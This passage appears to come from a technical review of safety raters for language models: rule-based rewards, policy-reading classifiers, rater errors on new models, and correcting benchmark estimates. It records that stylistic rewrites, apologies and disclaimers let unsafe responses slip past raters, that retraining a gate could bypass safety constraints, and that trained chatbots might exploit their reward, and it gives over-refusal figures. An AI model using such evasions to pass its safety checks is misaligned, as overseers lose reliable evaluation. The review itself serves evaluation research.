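Agreement is higher partly because an expert's contribution is part of the final gap, so the expert and the whole model tend to agree on pairs where that contribution is large. Removing an expert is a better test of its influence, and on that test the three measures were about equal. Agreement can also be high when individual experts add little. In a model trained without the extra terms, agreement was 99.8% because all the experts had learned nearly the same thing. Removing one changed only 0.02% of results.

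The written descriptions are stronger evidence for the method. A second language model judged whether new pairs fitted each description, and the team correlated its answers with the experts' contributions. The correlation was 0.42 on Reddit and 0.36 on the general data, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for their earlier method based on the gate's weights. Five people also rated the new example sets as the most coherent. The new method was about one to two points less accurate than the earlier sparse model.

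None of the 20 descriptions for the general dataset mentions harm, but one expert rewards "detailed, structured explanations rather than refusals or deflections", which matters if the model is used to rate safety. The earlier method found three experts for harmful requests in a model trained on the same data, but couldn't show which answers they scored higher. It makes sense to use both methods, first the gate's weights to find the experts that handle dangerous prompts, then the contributions to see what those experts reward.

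### When a gate is worth its data

Published evidence for gating in safety raters is limited. In a comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues, a gate performed only slightly better than equal weights and worse than ENCORE's fixed weights.

A gate also has far more parameters to learn than a set of fixed weights, which needs only one per head. A gate of ArmoRM's size has about 6.3 million parameters, roughly 80 times as many as ArmoRM's 19 heads combined. Pairs on which every head scores the same response higher add little training signal, since any weights would rank them correctly. The gate mainly needs pairs on which the heads disagree, across every kind of prompt the rater will encounter, and these pairs are scarcest for rare harms.

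A team can test with little effort whether its weights should depend on the prompt. It fits one set of weights to all its labelled pairs, then fits separate sets to the pairs with dangerous prompts and those with ordinary prompts, and compares the results on new pairs. If the separate sets do no better, a gate would add ways to fail without much benefit. If they do better, two sets of weights and a classifier that chooses between them may be enough. A full gate makes sense when many kinds of prompt need clearly different weights and the team has enough pairs to learn and test the weights for each kind.

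A gate may also be worthwhile when priorities change often, because a team can retrain it without changing the experts. In their June paper, Wang, Mu and colleagues adjusted only the gate, using 50 examples of a new preference. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points for their sparse model but by only 0.6 for ArmoRM, so the benefit depends heavily on the experts. The new preferences were for qualities such as humour and scientific rigour, not safety, and the researchers warn that people could use the same technique to bypass safety constraints.

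## Raters that read the safety policy as text

The gate in a rater like ArmoRM can only reweight existing heads, so an operator who wants it to score legal advice as well has to collect labels, train a new head and test it. An operator can instead use a rater that takes the rule as text, along with the prompt and the response, and change a safety dimension by editing a sentence. Sparrow's rule model worked this way in 2022, but it learned from human ratings of a fixed list of rules. Newer raters are meant to handle rules that were not in their training data.

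### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, split a sample safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a response, which they called propositions. One is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it criticises the user's morals. A language model reads each proposition with the conversation, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. Five more features give the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The final reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

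$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The set of features depends on whether the prompt calls for an answer, a firm refusal or a gentle one. To fit the weights, the team generated four responses of known quality for each of several thousand prompts. For every pair in which response $a$ was better than response $b$, they minimised the hinge loss

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big),$$

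which is zero once the better response leads by a full point.

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the helpfulness model scores working code at 2.0, a polite refusal at 0.5 and a scolding refusal at 0.4. The weights are +1 for refusing, −1.5 for criticising the user and −3 for disallowed content, and each proposition is either true or false. The totals are −1.0 for the code, 1.5 for the polite refusal and −0.1 for the scolding one. This order is correct, but the scolding refusal scores only 0.9 above the code, so this pair still has a loss of 0.1.

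Fitting so few weights takes minutes on a laptop. The method needed human labels for only 518 responses, which the team used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, classified 94% of propositions correctly, while one trained with about 0.5% of its compute got 75% right.

The team trained three versions of a large chatbot. For the first two columns below, researchers judged responses without seeing which version had written them. For the third, Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, judged the responses.

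| Training reward | Safe | Harmless requests not refused | Safe on dangerous WildChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

The version trained with rules avoided most of the over-refusal seen in the version trained with human labels, but it was less safe. The difference in safety looks small in the first column because 283 of its 353 prompts were harmless. On the 790 dangerous prompts in the last column, the version trained with rules gave unsafe answers four times as often (4.8% against 1.2%).

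Mistakes were also easier to fix in the rules than in the human labels. The first chatbot trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because too few of the comparisons ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The team had to insert bad refusals by hand and retrain the reward model. With rules, a developer can correct a proposition and refit the weights.

### Log-odds over ten facets

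*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a judge that needs no fitted weights. It reads the response ten times, each time with instructions about one kind of harm, or facet, such as fraud, self-harm or medical safety. The score for facet $f$ is the log-odds of the judge's next word:

$$S_f = \log P(\text{safe}) - \log P(\text{unsafe})$$

Each probability is the sum of the probabilities of the word's spelling variants. A response counts as safe only if most facets score above 1.0 and none scores below −0.5. If "safe" and "unsafe" are the only likely words, those thresholds correspond to 73% and 38% probabilities of "safe". An unsafe response gets a reward of −1, a safe one gets 1.25, and a safe one that is also friendly and constructive gets 2.5.

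A response that scores 4.0 on nine facets and −0.6 on the tenth fails, even though its average is 3.54. This kind of limit stops high scores from making up for a low one, but the reward discards most of the detail in the log-odds. A response that narrowly fails on one facet gets the same −1 as one that fails on all ten, and raising the failing facet in the example above from −0.6 to −0.4 would add at least 2.25 points. The judge was also a frozen copy of the Qwen model that the team was training, so the two probably shared blind spots. The study tested a different training technique and didn't compare this reward with other ways of scoring safety.

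### Training a rater to follow changes in the policy

Jiang and colleagues use the same log-odds as a score, but train the model that produces them. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and takes the policy, the conversation and the last response as input. Most of the training data pairs existing conversations with changed policies, so new policies need no new human labels.

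One kind of change adds or drops whole categories. Under a policy that covers only violence and hate, the reply that gives a food blogger's home address is labeled safe. A language model writes a new category that the reply violates, such as revealing where a named person lives, and adding it to the policy changes the label to unsafe. The model also writes a category that the reply doesn't violate, and adding that one doesn't change the label. Earlier classifiers, such as Llama Guard, learned only from dropped categories. Dropping a category can change an unsafe label to safe, but never the reverse.

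The other kind of change makes a category stricter or more lenient. A language model lists the subcategories of, say, violence and sorts them by severity. It then writes a series of guidelines. The first bans only the worst subcategory, and each later one bans one more. Language models don't always follow such instructions, and some of the supposedly lenient guidelines led to more flagged responses than stricter ones did.

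The team therefore tested every pair of guidelines. A classifier should flag nearly all of the same responses under the strict version as it does under the lenient one. If it flags $n$ responses under the lenient version and $k$ of those under the strict one, the team kept the pair only when the lower 95% confidence limit for the true share, estimated from $k/n$, was above 0.95. Even with no exceptions, a pair needs at least 59 responses flagged under the lenient version to pass, and with 200 it can have up to four exceptions.

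The test doesn't exclude pairs of guidelines that mean the same thing. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the pairs that passed and found that 85% were in the intended order. Some of the rest may have no real difference in strictness.

### The loss for one strict–lenient pair

CSRM learns from two losses. The classification loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The ranking loss compares the log-odds $s$ of the same response under the two guidelines:

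$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{lenient}} - s_{\text{strict}}\big), \qquad s = \log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose the response is a war story that mentions blood. The lenient guideline bans only severed limbs, and the strict one bans any blood. CSRM gives a 90% probability of "safe" under the lenient guideline and 30% under the strict one.

| Guideline | P(safe) | P(unsafe) | Log-odds |
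|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| Strict | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.85 |

The difference is 3.04 and the loss is 0.05. If the model had barely responded to the change and given 85% under the strict guideline, the difference would be 0.46 and the loss 0.49.

The formula printed in the paper has the two terms swapped. It would give the first, correct pair of scores a loss of 3.09 and train the model to rate responses as safer under stricter rules. This is probably a misprint, since the trained model gives higher scores under permissive rules. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the sign.

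The paper's formula also allows a minimum margin between the two scores, but a margin of zero worked best. On a smaller Qwen model, raising the margin to 1 cut F1 on unfamiliar policies from 0.89 to 0.76. The statistical test can show that one guideline is stricter than another, but not by how much, so a fixed margin has no basis in the data.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar policies

CoSApien is one of two benchmarks that test raters on policies outside their training data. It has five policies written for different organisations, such as a game developer and a public prosecutor, and 40 prompts for each policy. Jiang and colleagues had a weakly aligned Mistral model answer the prompts and used its 200 responses as the test set.

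*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynaBench. Its 543 test conversations have policies with an average of 14 rules and as many as 91. Many of the rules, such as a ban on offering discounts, have little to do with safety. Three people checked 25 of the test conversations and agreed with 24 of the labels, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

The same team trained DynaGuard, a family of classifiers that read the policy and can explain their verdicts. They built about 40,000 training policies from a bank of 5,000 rules. GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time, which is easier than judging the whole policy at once. DynaGuard learned to give the combined verdict for all the rules in a policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reads the policy, but always reasons in text before it answers.

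| Rater | CoSApien F1 | CoSApien calibration error | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRM | 94.6% | 0.076 | 75.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 86.9% | 0.156 | 38.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 85.9% | 0.177 | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 81.4% | 0.169 | 73.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 78.2% | 0.196 | 73.1% |

CSRM's lead on CoSApien is large, even for a test with only 200 responses, but its lead on DynaBench is small. The Llama model CSRM was trained from scored only 2.4 points lower on DynaBench, and sampling error on the test's 543 conversations is about 2 points. The comparison with DynaGuard is also uneven. Because CSRM can't read the longest policies, Jiang and colleagues gave it only the 20 rules that best matched each conversation in a keyword search, and had it rate each turn separately. They took DynaGuard's score from the original DynaGuard paper, in which the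 model had to find the relevant rules itself.

Removing parts of CSRM's training shows what each contributed.

| Training | CoSApien F1 | CoSApien calibration error | Safe RLHF pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.6% | 0.076 | 76.3% |
| Without added categories | 81.5% | 0.123 | 76.6% |
| Without strict–lenient pairs either | 82.4% | 0.141 | 66.1% |

The added categories account for the whole gain in F1, and the strict–lenient pairs account for the gain in ranking. Jiang and colleagues also credit the pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but the added categories reduced calibration error more than the pairs did on CoSApien (by 0.047, compared with 0.018) and BeaverTails, though not on WildGuardMix.

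### CSRM as a training reward

Jiang and colleagues trained a Mistral chatbot on each of the five CoSApien policies, using CSRM, Llama Guard 3 or the prompted Llama model as the safety reward. With online reinforcement learning, the chatbots trained with CSRM had the best combined score on all five policies. But the chatbots trained with the prompted Llama model were safer on all five.

The Arab Publisher policy, written for a publisher of children's books, has one of the largest gaps. Among other things, it bans mentions of alcohol and pork.

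| Safety reward | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRM | 0.77 | 4.75 | 3.60 |
| Prompted Llama | 0.92 | 3.80 | 3.48 |

The researchers may be right that the second chatbot is too cautious, but their judgment depends on the combined score, which multiplies safety by helpfulness for each response. If safety is always 1 or 0, as seems likely from the figures, an unsafe answer adds nothing to the total, just like a useless one. A children's publisher would probably prefer to subtract the helpfulness of unsafe answers, which would put the prompted Llama model ahead, by about 3.15 to 2.46. With that change, the Llama model would also win on the public prosecutor's policy, while CSRM would still win on the other three.

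CSRM's safety deficit nearly disappeared with an offline method, which trains on a fixed set of responses. Chatbots trained with CSRM this way were about as safe as those trained with the prompted Llama model, or safer, and were also more helpful on four of the five policies. The researchers did not study whether a chatbot trained with CSRM could learn to exploit it.

### Does the verdict depend on the written rule?

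A rater can score well on these benchmarks by recognising content that most policies forbid, while making little use of the policy it is given. Testers can check for this by changing the policy and keeping the response the same.

Jiang and colleagues tested how CSRM responds to policy changes, using BeaverTails responses that each violated a single category. With the full policy, CSRM classified 84% of them as unsafe. With the relevant category removed, it still classified 72% as unsafe, although some of those responses may have broken another rule. With the category replaced by an explicit permission, the figure fell to 14%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a remaining bias towards common safety norms. An operator who wants to permit something is therefore better off adding an explicit permission than just deleting the ban.

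Contradictory policies gave less predictable results. When a policy both banned and permitted the same content, CSRM rated 83% of the financial crime responses unsafe but only 9% of the privacy responses. Such conflicts can easily arise in long policies with several authors, so they are worth checking for before deployment.

DynaGuard has a similar weakness, even though it was trained on thousands of policies. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) removed only the violated rules from policies, which should have changed the verdict to safe. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict 36% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary Qwen model half its size and 82% for a version of that model that reasons first. Shuffling the order of the rules, which should change nothing, lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy on another benchmark from 81.7% to 74.2%.

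### Speed, and newer raters

Reasoning seems to help a rater follow the policy, but it is slow. Li, Zhao and Xiao timed several raters on one GPU, with each rater handling one conversation at a time. DynaGuard-4B took an average of 0.23 seconds per conversation and the reasoning Qwen model took 8.4 seconds. Each run of Jiang and colleagues' online training needed about 41,000 ratings (1,024 prompts, eight responses to each, five passes). Producing these one at a time would take under three hours with DynaGuard-4B and four days with the Qwen model, though batching would shorten both times.

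DynaGuard can skip the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. Hoover and colleagues report an F1 of 72.5% on DynaBench without reasoning and 73.1% with it.

LPG, released in May 2026, is a compromise between the two. Before giving its verdict, it computes ten hidden vectors instead of writing out its reasoning. Four represent the user's intent and six represent the relevant rules. During training, it learns to match the hidden states of a model that does write out its reasoning. The verdict is a short text that names the violated rules, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

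LPG took 0.75 seconds per conversation and averaged 77.9% F1 on two benchmarks, compared with 68.2% for DynaGuard-8B. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark, whose training data was used to train LPG. On a harder version of DynaBench, with shuffled and removed rules, LPG scored 58.8% and DynaGuard-8B scored 56.6%. On web-agent tasks new to LPG, it scored 77.9% and DynaGuard-4B scored 77.0%.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested both models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the labels for every policy. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal version. This measure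 is harsh, since a rater that is right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would be right on all seven only 48% of the time.

OpenAI also warns that the models are too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. For its internal version, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what to check, and sometimes runs the check while the user reads the answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* added teen safety policies that developers can paste into the model's input.

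There is little evidence on how well these raters would work as training rewards. Jiang and colleagues argue that classifiers and reasoning judges give poor reward signals, and the calibration errors for DynaGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard on CoSApien fit that argument. But Jiang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with either model. The prompted Llama model was nearly as badly calibrated and still produced the safest chatbots in the online runs.

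### Fixed heads or a written policy?

A rater that reads the whole policy usually gives a single overall score. To get a separate score for each dimension, an operator has to run it once per rule, as with the ten-facet judge. A model with fixed heads gives every score in one pass. If the rater works well with the conversation placed before the rule in its input, the runs can share most of their computation.

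Fixed heads can also be more accurate when there is enough training data. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For a dimension that rarely changes and applies to all traffic, such as sexual content involving minors, collecting the labels to train a head is probably worthwhile. A written rule suits requirements that differ between customers or change every few months.

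A rater that reads the policy and a trained head also work well in sequence. A team can start with a written rule, revise it as difficult cases come up, and use the rater to label responses once the wording is stable. After people have checked a sample of those labels, the team can train the head on them.

Editing a rule is quick, but each edit requires new tests, including tests of the unchanged rules. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one category with a permission, the share of responses that CSRM rated unsafe in the other categories shifted by 4 percentage points. A much smaller shift could matter for a filter set to flag 0.1% of safe responses.

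## How raters perform on responses from new models

A rater needs new tests when the responses it rates change, as well as when the rules change. Developers train a rater on responses from the models available at the time, then use it to rate responses from later models. Its error rates on the newer responses can be very different from the ones its developers published.

### Why unfamiliar responses cause mistakes

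A rater learns whatever separates safe from unsafe responses in its training data, including features unrelated to safety. Suppose all the training responses came from an older chatbot that either apologised and refused or answered in full. A rater could do well on them by treating apologies as safe and long numbered lists as unsafe. A newer model might answer a dangerous question with a long numbered list of precautions, or apologise and then give the instructions anyway, and the rater would misjudge both.

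*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of style alone by having a language model rewrite each of 100 labelled responses, half of them unsafe, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator who saw only the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how many of the 50 unsafe responses each rater missed.

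| Rater | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Llama Guard 3 handled the unsafe stories well, but it wrongly flagged 9 of the 50 safe stories, compared with 6 of the originals. A change of one or two responses means little in a sample this small. The HarmBench classifier's increase from 6 misses to 18 is too large to be chance, and nobody had written the stories to fool it.

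Polite phrases have a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Xie and colleagues describe a chatbot that wrote a tweet calling climate change a hoax, then added a note disowning it. People counted this as compliance, but the judge trained for SORRY-Bench classified it as a refusal. When a chatbot was asked for a website promoting eating disorders and instead produced a detailed numbered plan for a site about healthy living, the same judge wrongly classified the response as compliance.

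Partial answers are hard to rate even when the rater understands the text. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, had other raters check 5,000 of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts. The raters agreed well on whether a chatbot had refused a harmless request, with a kappa of 0.75 after weighting the sample to match the full evaluation. On whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request, kappa was only 0.40 with one rater and 0.46 with another. Almost all of that disagreement came from dual-use and partly compliant answers, which gpt-oss-safeguard counted as harmful and the others accepted. Models trained to help as far as the safety policy allows probably write more of these answers than models trained to refuse.

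Newer models also write more text for the rater to read. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests the effect of this length by surrounding a harmful passage with harmless filler and measuring how far a rater's F1 falls as the filler gets longer. It also moves the passage between the start, middle and end, because a rater may detect harm more reliably in some positions than in others.

Reasoning models can reveal harmful details in their reasoning that they leave out of the final answer. *SafeKey* (2025) checked raters on 50 responses from a small reasoning model. Of the 19 harmful responses, Llama Guard 3 caught 13 and GPT-4o caught 17. GPT-4o's most common mistake was to pass a response because its answer included a disclaimer, even though the reasoning had already revealed unsafe information. An operator has to decide whether users will see the reasoning, and then label and rate the text that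 users will see.

Some harms may be missing from the older responses used to train a rater. A small chatbot from 2023, asked for malware, might have produced code that didn't run, so a rater trained on its responses would have few examples of working malware. The rater's privacy or cyber-abuse head may then be unreliable on a more capable model, even though the safety policy, prompts and category names haven't changed.

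### Holding out whole models

Developers usually test a rater on a random share of the labelled responses that they held out from training. This measures how well it rates more responses from the same models, which is easier than rating responses from a new model.

SORRY-Bench illustrates what a random split can and can't measure. Xie and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 440 unsafe requests, half to the original wording and half to reworded, translated or encoded versions. Six of the researchers labelled all 7,040 responses. The team used six responses per request for training (2,640 in total) and the other ten for testing (4,400). The table gives each rater's errors on the test responses, counting compliance as unsafe and refusal as safe.

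| Rater | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained on the labels | 6.6% | 8.9% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 20.4% | 3.5% | 0.79 |
| WildGuard | 2.3% | 26.2% | 0.61 |
| HarmBench classifier | 51.5% | 2.8% | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0.41 |

The Mistral model was trained on six labelled responses to every request in the test, while the ready-made raters were trained on none of them. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They then used the Mistral model to grade 56 chatbots on the same 440 requests. Its training on those requests helps there too, but the test doesn't measure how accurate it is on chatbots whose responses weren't in its training data.

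The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of unsafe responses in the original set used by Eiras and colleagues and 52% in this dataset. Some of the difference arises because SORRY-Bench counts compliance with requests for legal or medical advice as unsafe. Even so, the published error rate on one dataset did not predict the error rate on the other.

A rater's performance can drop severely on responses unlike those it was trained on. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry for classifying the safety of models' reasoning. A multilingual classifier scored 0.834 on randomly held-out examples but 0.448 on the competition's test set, which came from a different distribution. All of the team's supervised classifiers failed in this way. Choosing between them by their scores on the held-out examples favoured those that relied on features specific to the training data.

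A better test is to leave out one model at a time. With responses from eight models, the team trains the rater eight times, each time on seven models, and tests it on the eighth. Some details affect whether the test is realistic:

- Models from one family should be left out together, because a rater that has seen the 70-billion-parameter version of a chatbot has a good idea of how the 8-billion-parameter version writes.
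- The test prompts should be new as well. Otherwise the rater can recognise a prompt and remember which answers to it were unsafe.
- The team should set the threshold using the training models only. In real use, it would have no labels for the new model yet.

Training a large rater eight times may take too much compute. Leaving out only the newest model family is a reasonable substitute, and it resembles the situation after release, when the rater will score responses from new models.

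The results should include a false-safe and a false-unsafe rate for each model whose responses are rated. If a rater misses 5% of unsafe responses from four models and 40% from a fifth, its average of 12% is too high for the first four and too low for the fifth. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, tested three Arabic language models as judges by having them sort responses into four classes, with 480 responses from each source, and comparing the results with human labels. Fanar 2 matched the human labels on 65.6% of responses from another model, Karnak, but on only 38.3% of its own.

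Estimating a false-safe rate near 10% to within 6 points takes about 100 unsafe responses per model. Testing a rater with ten heads takes that many for each head, so a full test on eight models would take 8,000 unsafe labels. Few teams could collect that many, but the others can test the most serious dimensions fully and pool the rest, as long as they report which ones they pooled.

Small classifiers can perform well on responses from new models. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) tested them on 42,899 responses from four frontier models. Neither these models nor the two benchmarks that supplied the prompts appeared in the training data. A classifier with 150 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.94. The paper describes the labels as human-adjudicated but also refers to judges that follow the benchmarks' official protocols, so the AUC may partly measure agreement with other raters.

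### The Coin Flip audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, reports much worse results. It compares four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) with human labels for 6,642 responses. The responses came from Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen 3 32B, which were given 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, both unchanged and with several kinds of attack. People labelled the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful.

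The main comparison used a balanced set in which half the responses were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. On requests sent unchanged, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma. The set had 2,746 responses, or about 137 for each combination of model and attack, which gives each figure a standard error of about 4 points. Neither figure is therefore clearly different from guessing, and the gap between the two models is only just larger than chance would explain.

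Moving the threshold would not have helped much, because JailJudge's AUC on responses from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Combining the judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to fail on the same responses. Three of the judges were right 51–59% of the time overall, but only 17–30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two rates would have been about the same for each judge. For some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people, so agreement between raters is weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

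The audit's main limitation is that people labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Every harmless response in the data is therefore a StrongREJECT false alarm. Because StrongREJECT flagged everything in the balanced set, it would score 50% there however accurate it is on ordinary responses, and judges that share some of its weaknesses will also score badly. The sample leaves out any harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, as well as the easy refusals that make up most responses in this kind of test. The figures therefore don't measure how the judges would perform on ordinary traffic, including how often they would miss harm.

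They do apply to a common use of raters, checking responses that another rater has flagged. If an operator sends flagged responses to a second rater instead of a person, the second rater will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

The paper also appears to swap two percentages. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, which is 22% and 78%, but reports them as 78% and 22%. The counts fit its statement elsewhere that responses become rarer as the harm score rises. So people judged that nearly four in five of the responses StrongREJECT flagged as harmful were harmless. The paper nonetheless calls the data "relatively balanced".

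False alarms matter even more when an evaluator generates many responses to one request and counts the model as broken if the rater flags any of them. A rater that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses will flag at least one of 100 safe responses 87% of the time, if its errors are independent. In one comparison, researchers multiplied each attack's apparent success rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually unsafe, and the attack with the highest rate fell to the lowest. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request before concluding that a model has failed.

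The paper also offers a set of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70%. But those requests were chosen because the judges had done well on them, so accuracy on new responses to the same requests may be lower.

### The MLCommons evaluators

The industry consortium MLCommons has to grade new models with each release of its benchmarks. For *AILuminate*, it combined several raters so that no single developer's model would decide the grades. Some were safety classifiers that it trained further, and others were general language models with special prompts. Three people labelled each training response, and MLCommons used the majority label. It keeps the choice of raters secret because a developer could otherwise use the same ensemble as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

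The team tuned the ensemble for a low false-safe rate because most of the models it tests rarely give unsafe answers, and missing one would be a serious error. The drawback is a high false-unsafe rate. The team considers rater error the largest source of uncertainty in its grades, ahead of the choice of prompts and random variation in the responses.

The ensemble for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026, has the same bias. It checks for a refusal and decodes any disguised text. It then gives the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for helping someone carry it out. In most categories, it rates the response unsafe if either score is 2. On the human-labelled set, the ensemble had the false-safe rate of 16.4% and false-unsafe rate of 37.9% mentioned earlier.

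Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 responses are unsafe. At those rates, the ensemble would flag 42 of the 50 unsafe responses and 360 of the 950 safe ones. Only about a tenth of those 402 flagged responses would be unsafe, and the share flagged would be about 40% for a model whose true rate is 5%.

Grading against a reference system doesn't solve this problem. Even if the ensemble's error rates are the same for every system, its errors push the ratio of flagged rates towards 1. If the reference gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and another system 15%, the true ratio is 3, which is graded "Poor", the lowest grade. The ensemble would flag 40% of the reference's answers and 45% of the other system's, a ratio of 1.1, which is graded "Good". A perfectly safe system would also get a "Good", with a ratio of 0.94. The top grade requires a flagged rate of 0.1% or less, which no system could reach unless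 the ensemble almost never gave a false alarm.

However, the published error rates can't hold for the benchmark's own responses. On the labelled set, the ensemble flagged 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones, so at those rates it would flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two. Across the eight systems in the benchmark, it flagged only 11.1% of responses to ordinary prompts and 18.7% of responses to attacks. Its false-unsafe rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark, unless it also caught very few of the unsafe responses.

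The labelled set differs enough from the benchmark to make this plausible. It has 859 responses from 12 systems, all to attack prompts built from 15 requests, whereas the benchmark used 264 requests. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability of 0.88, but only one person labelled each of the rest. The team found that the labels appeared to vary more with the system that wrote the response than with the annotator, and it plans to label responses from more systems.

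### Correcting for the rater's errors

If a team knows a rater's error rates, it can work back from the share of flagged responses to the share that are really unsafe. Let $\theta$ be the true unsafe share, $a$ the false-safe rate and $b$ the false-unsafe rate. The flagged share is

$$p = \theta(1-a) + (1-\theta)\,b,$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - b}{1 - a - b}.$$

With the Jailbreak Benchmark's rates and a flagged share of 40.2%, this gives $(0.402 - 0.379)/0.457 = 0.05$, the right answer. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language model judges. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, it works only if the rater does better than chance, so that the denominator is positive.

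The denominator, usually called $J$, also determines how much errors in $a$ and $b$ affect the estimate. If the false-unsafe rate $b$ were really 38.9% instead of 37.9%, the same flagged share would mean that 2.9% of responses were unsafe, rather than 5%.

The correction is unreliable when a team measures the error rates on one model and applies them to another. In the next example, a much better rater has a false-safe rate of 10% on both models, but its false-unsafe rate is 5% on model A and 10% on model B, whose style is less familiar to the rater.

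| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Flagged | 9.3% | 11.6% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Corrected with the model's own rates | 5.0% | 2.0% |

Model B is safer, but it appears less safe both in the raw figures and after the shared correction. A mismatch of $\delta$ in the false-unsafe rate shifts the estimate by $(1-\theta)\,\delta/J$. A 5-point mismatch shifts it by about 6 points here, and would shift it by about 10 with the Jailbreak Benchmark's $J$ of 0.457.

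*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this reversal, using biology questions with known answers instead of safety labels. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 that wrongly ruled out a lead for Gemma.

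Using separate error rates for each model removed the bias, but with such a low $J$ the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. A different method, called PPI++, did better. It starts from human labels on a sample of the new model's own responses and uses the rater only for a small adjustment:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the sample that people labelled unsafe, and $p_{\text{all}}$ and $p_{\text{sample}}$ are the shares the rater flagged among all responses and in the sample. The weight $\lambda$ is smaller for worse raters. Suppose people label 3% of the sample unsafe, the rater flags 11% of the sample and 12% of all responses, and $\lambda$ is 0.24. The estimate is then 3.2%. If the rater is useless, $\lambda$ goes to zero and the estimate is $\bar y$.

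In the biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its confidence interval excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ with its confidence interval. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the differences in $J$ were not significant, but the shared correction still produced a clear winner between two models that were practically tied.

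### Admitting a new model

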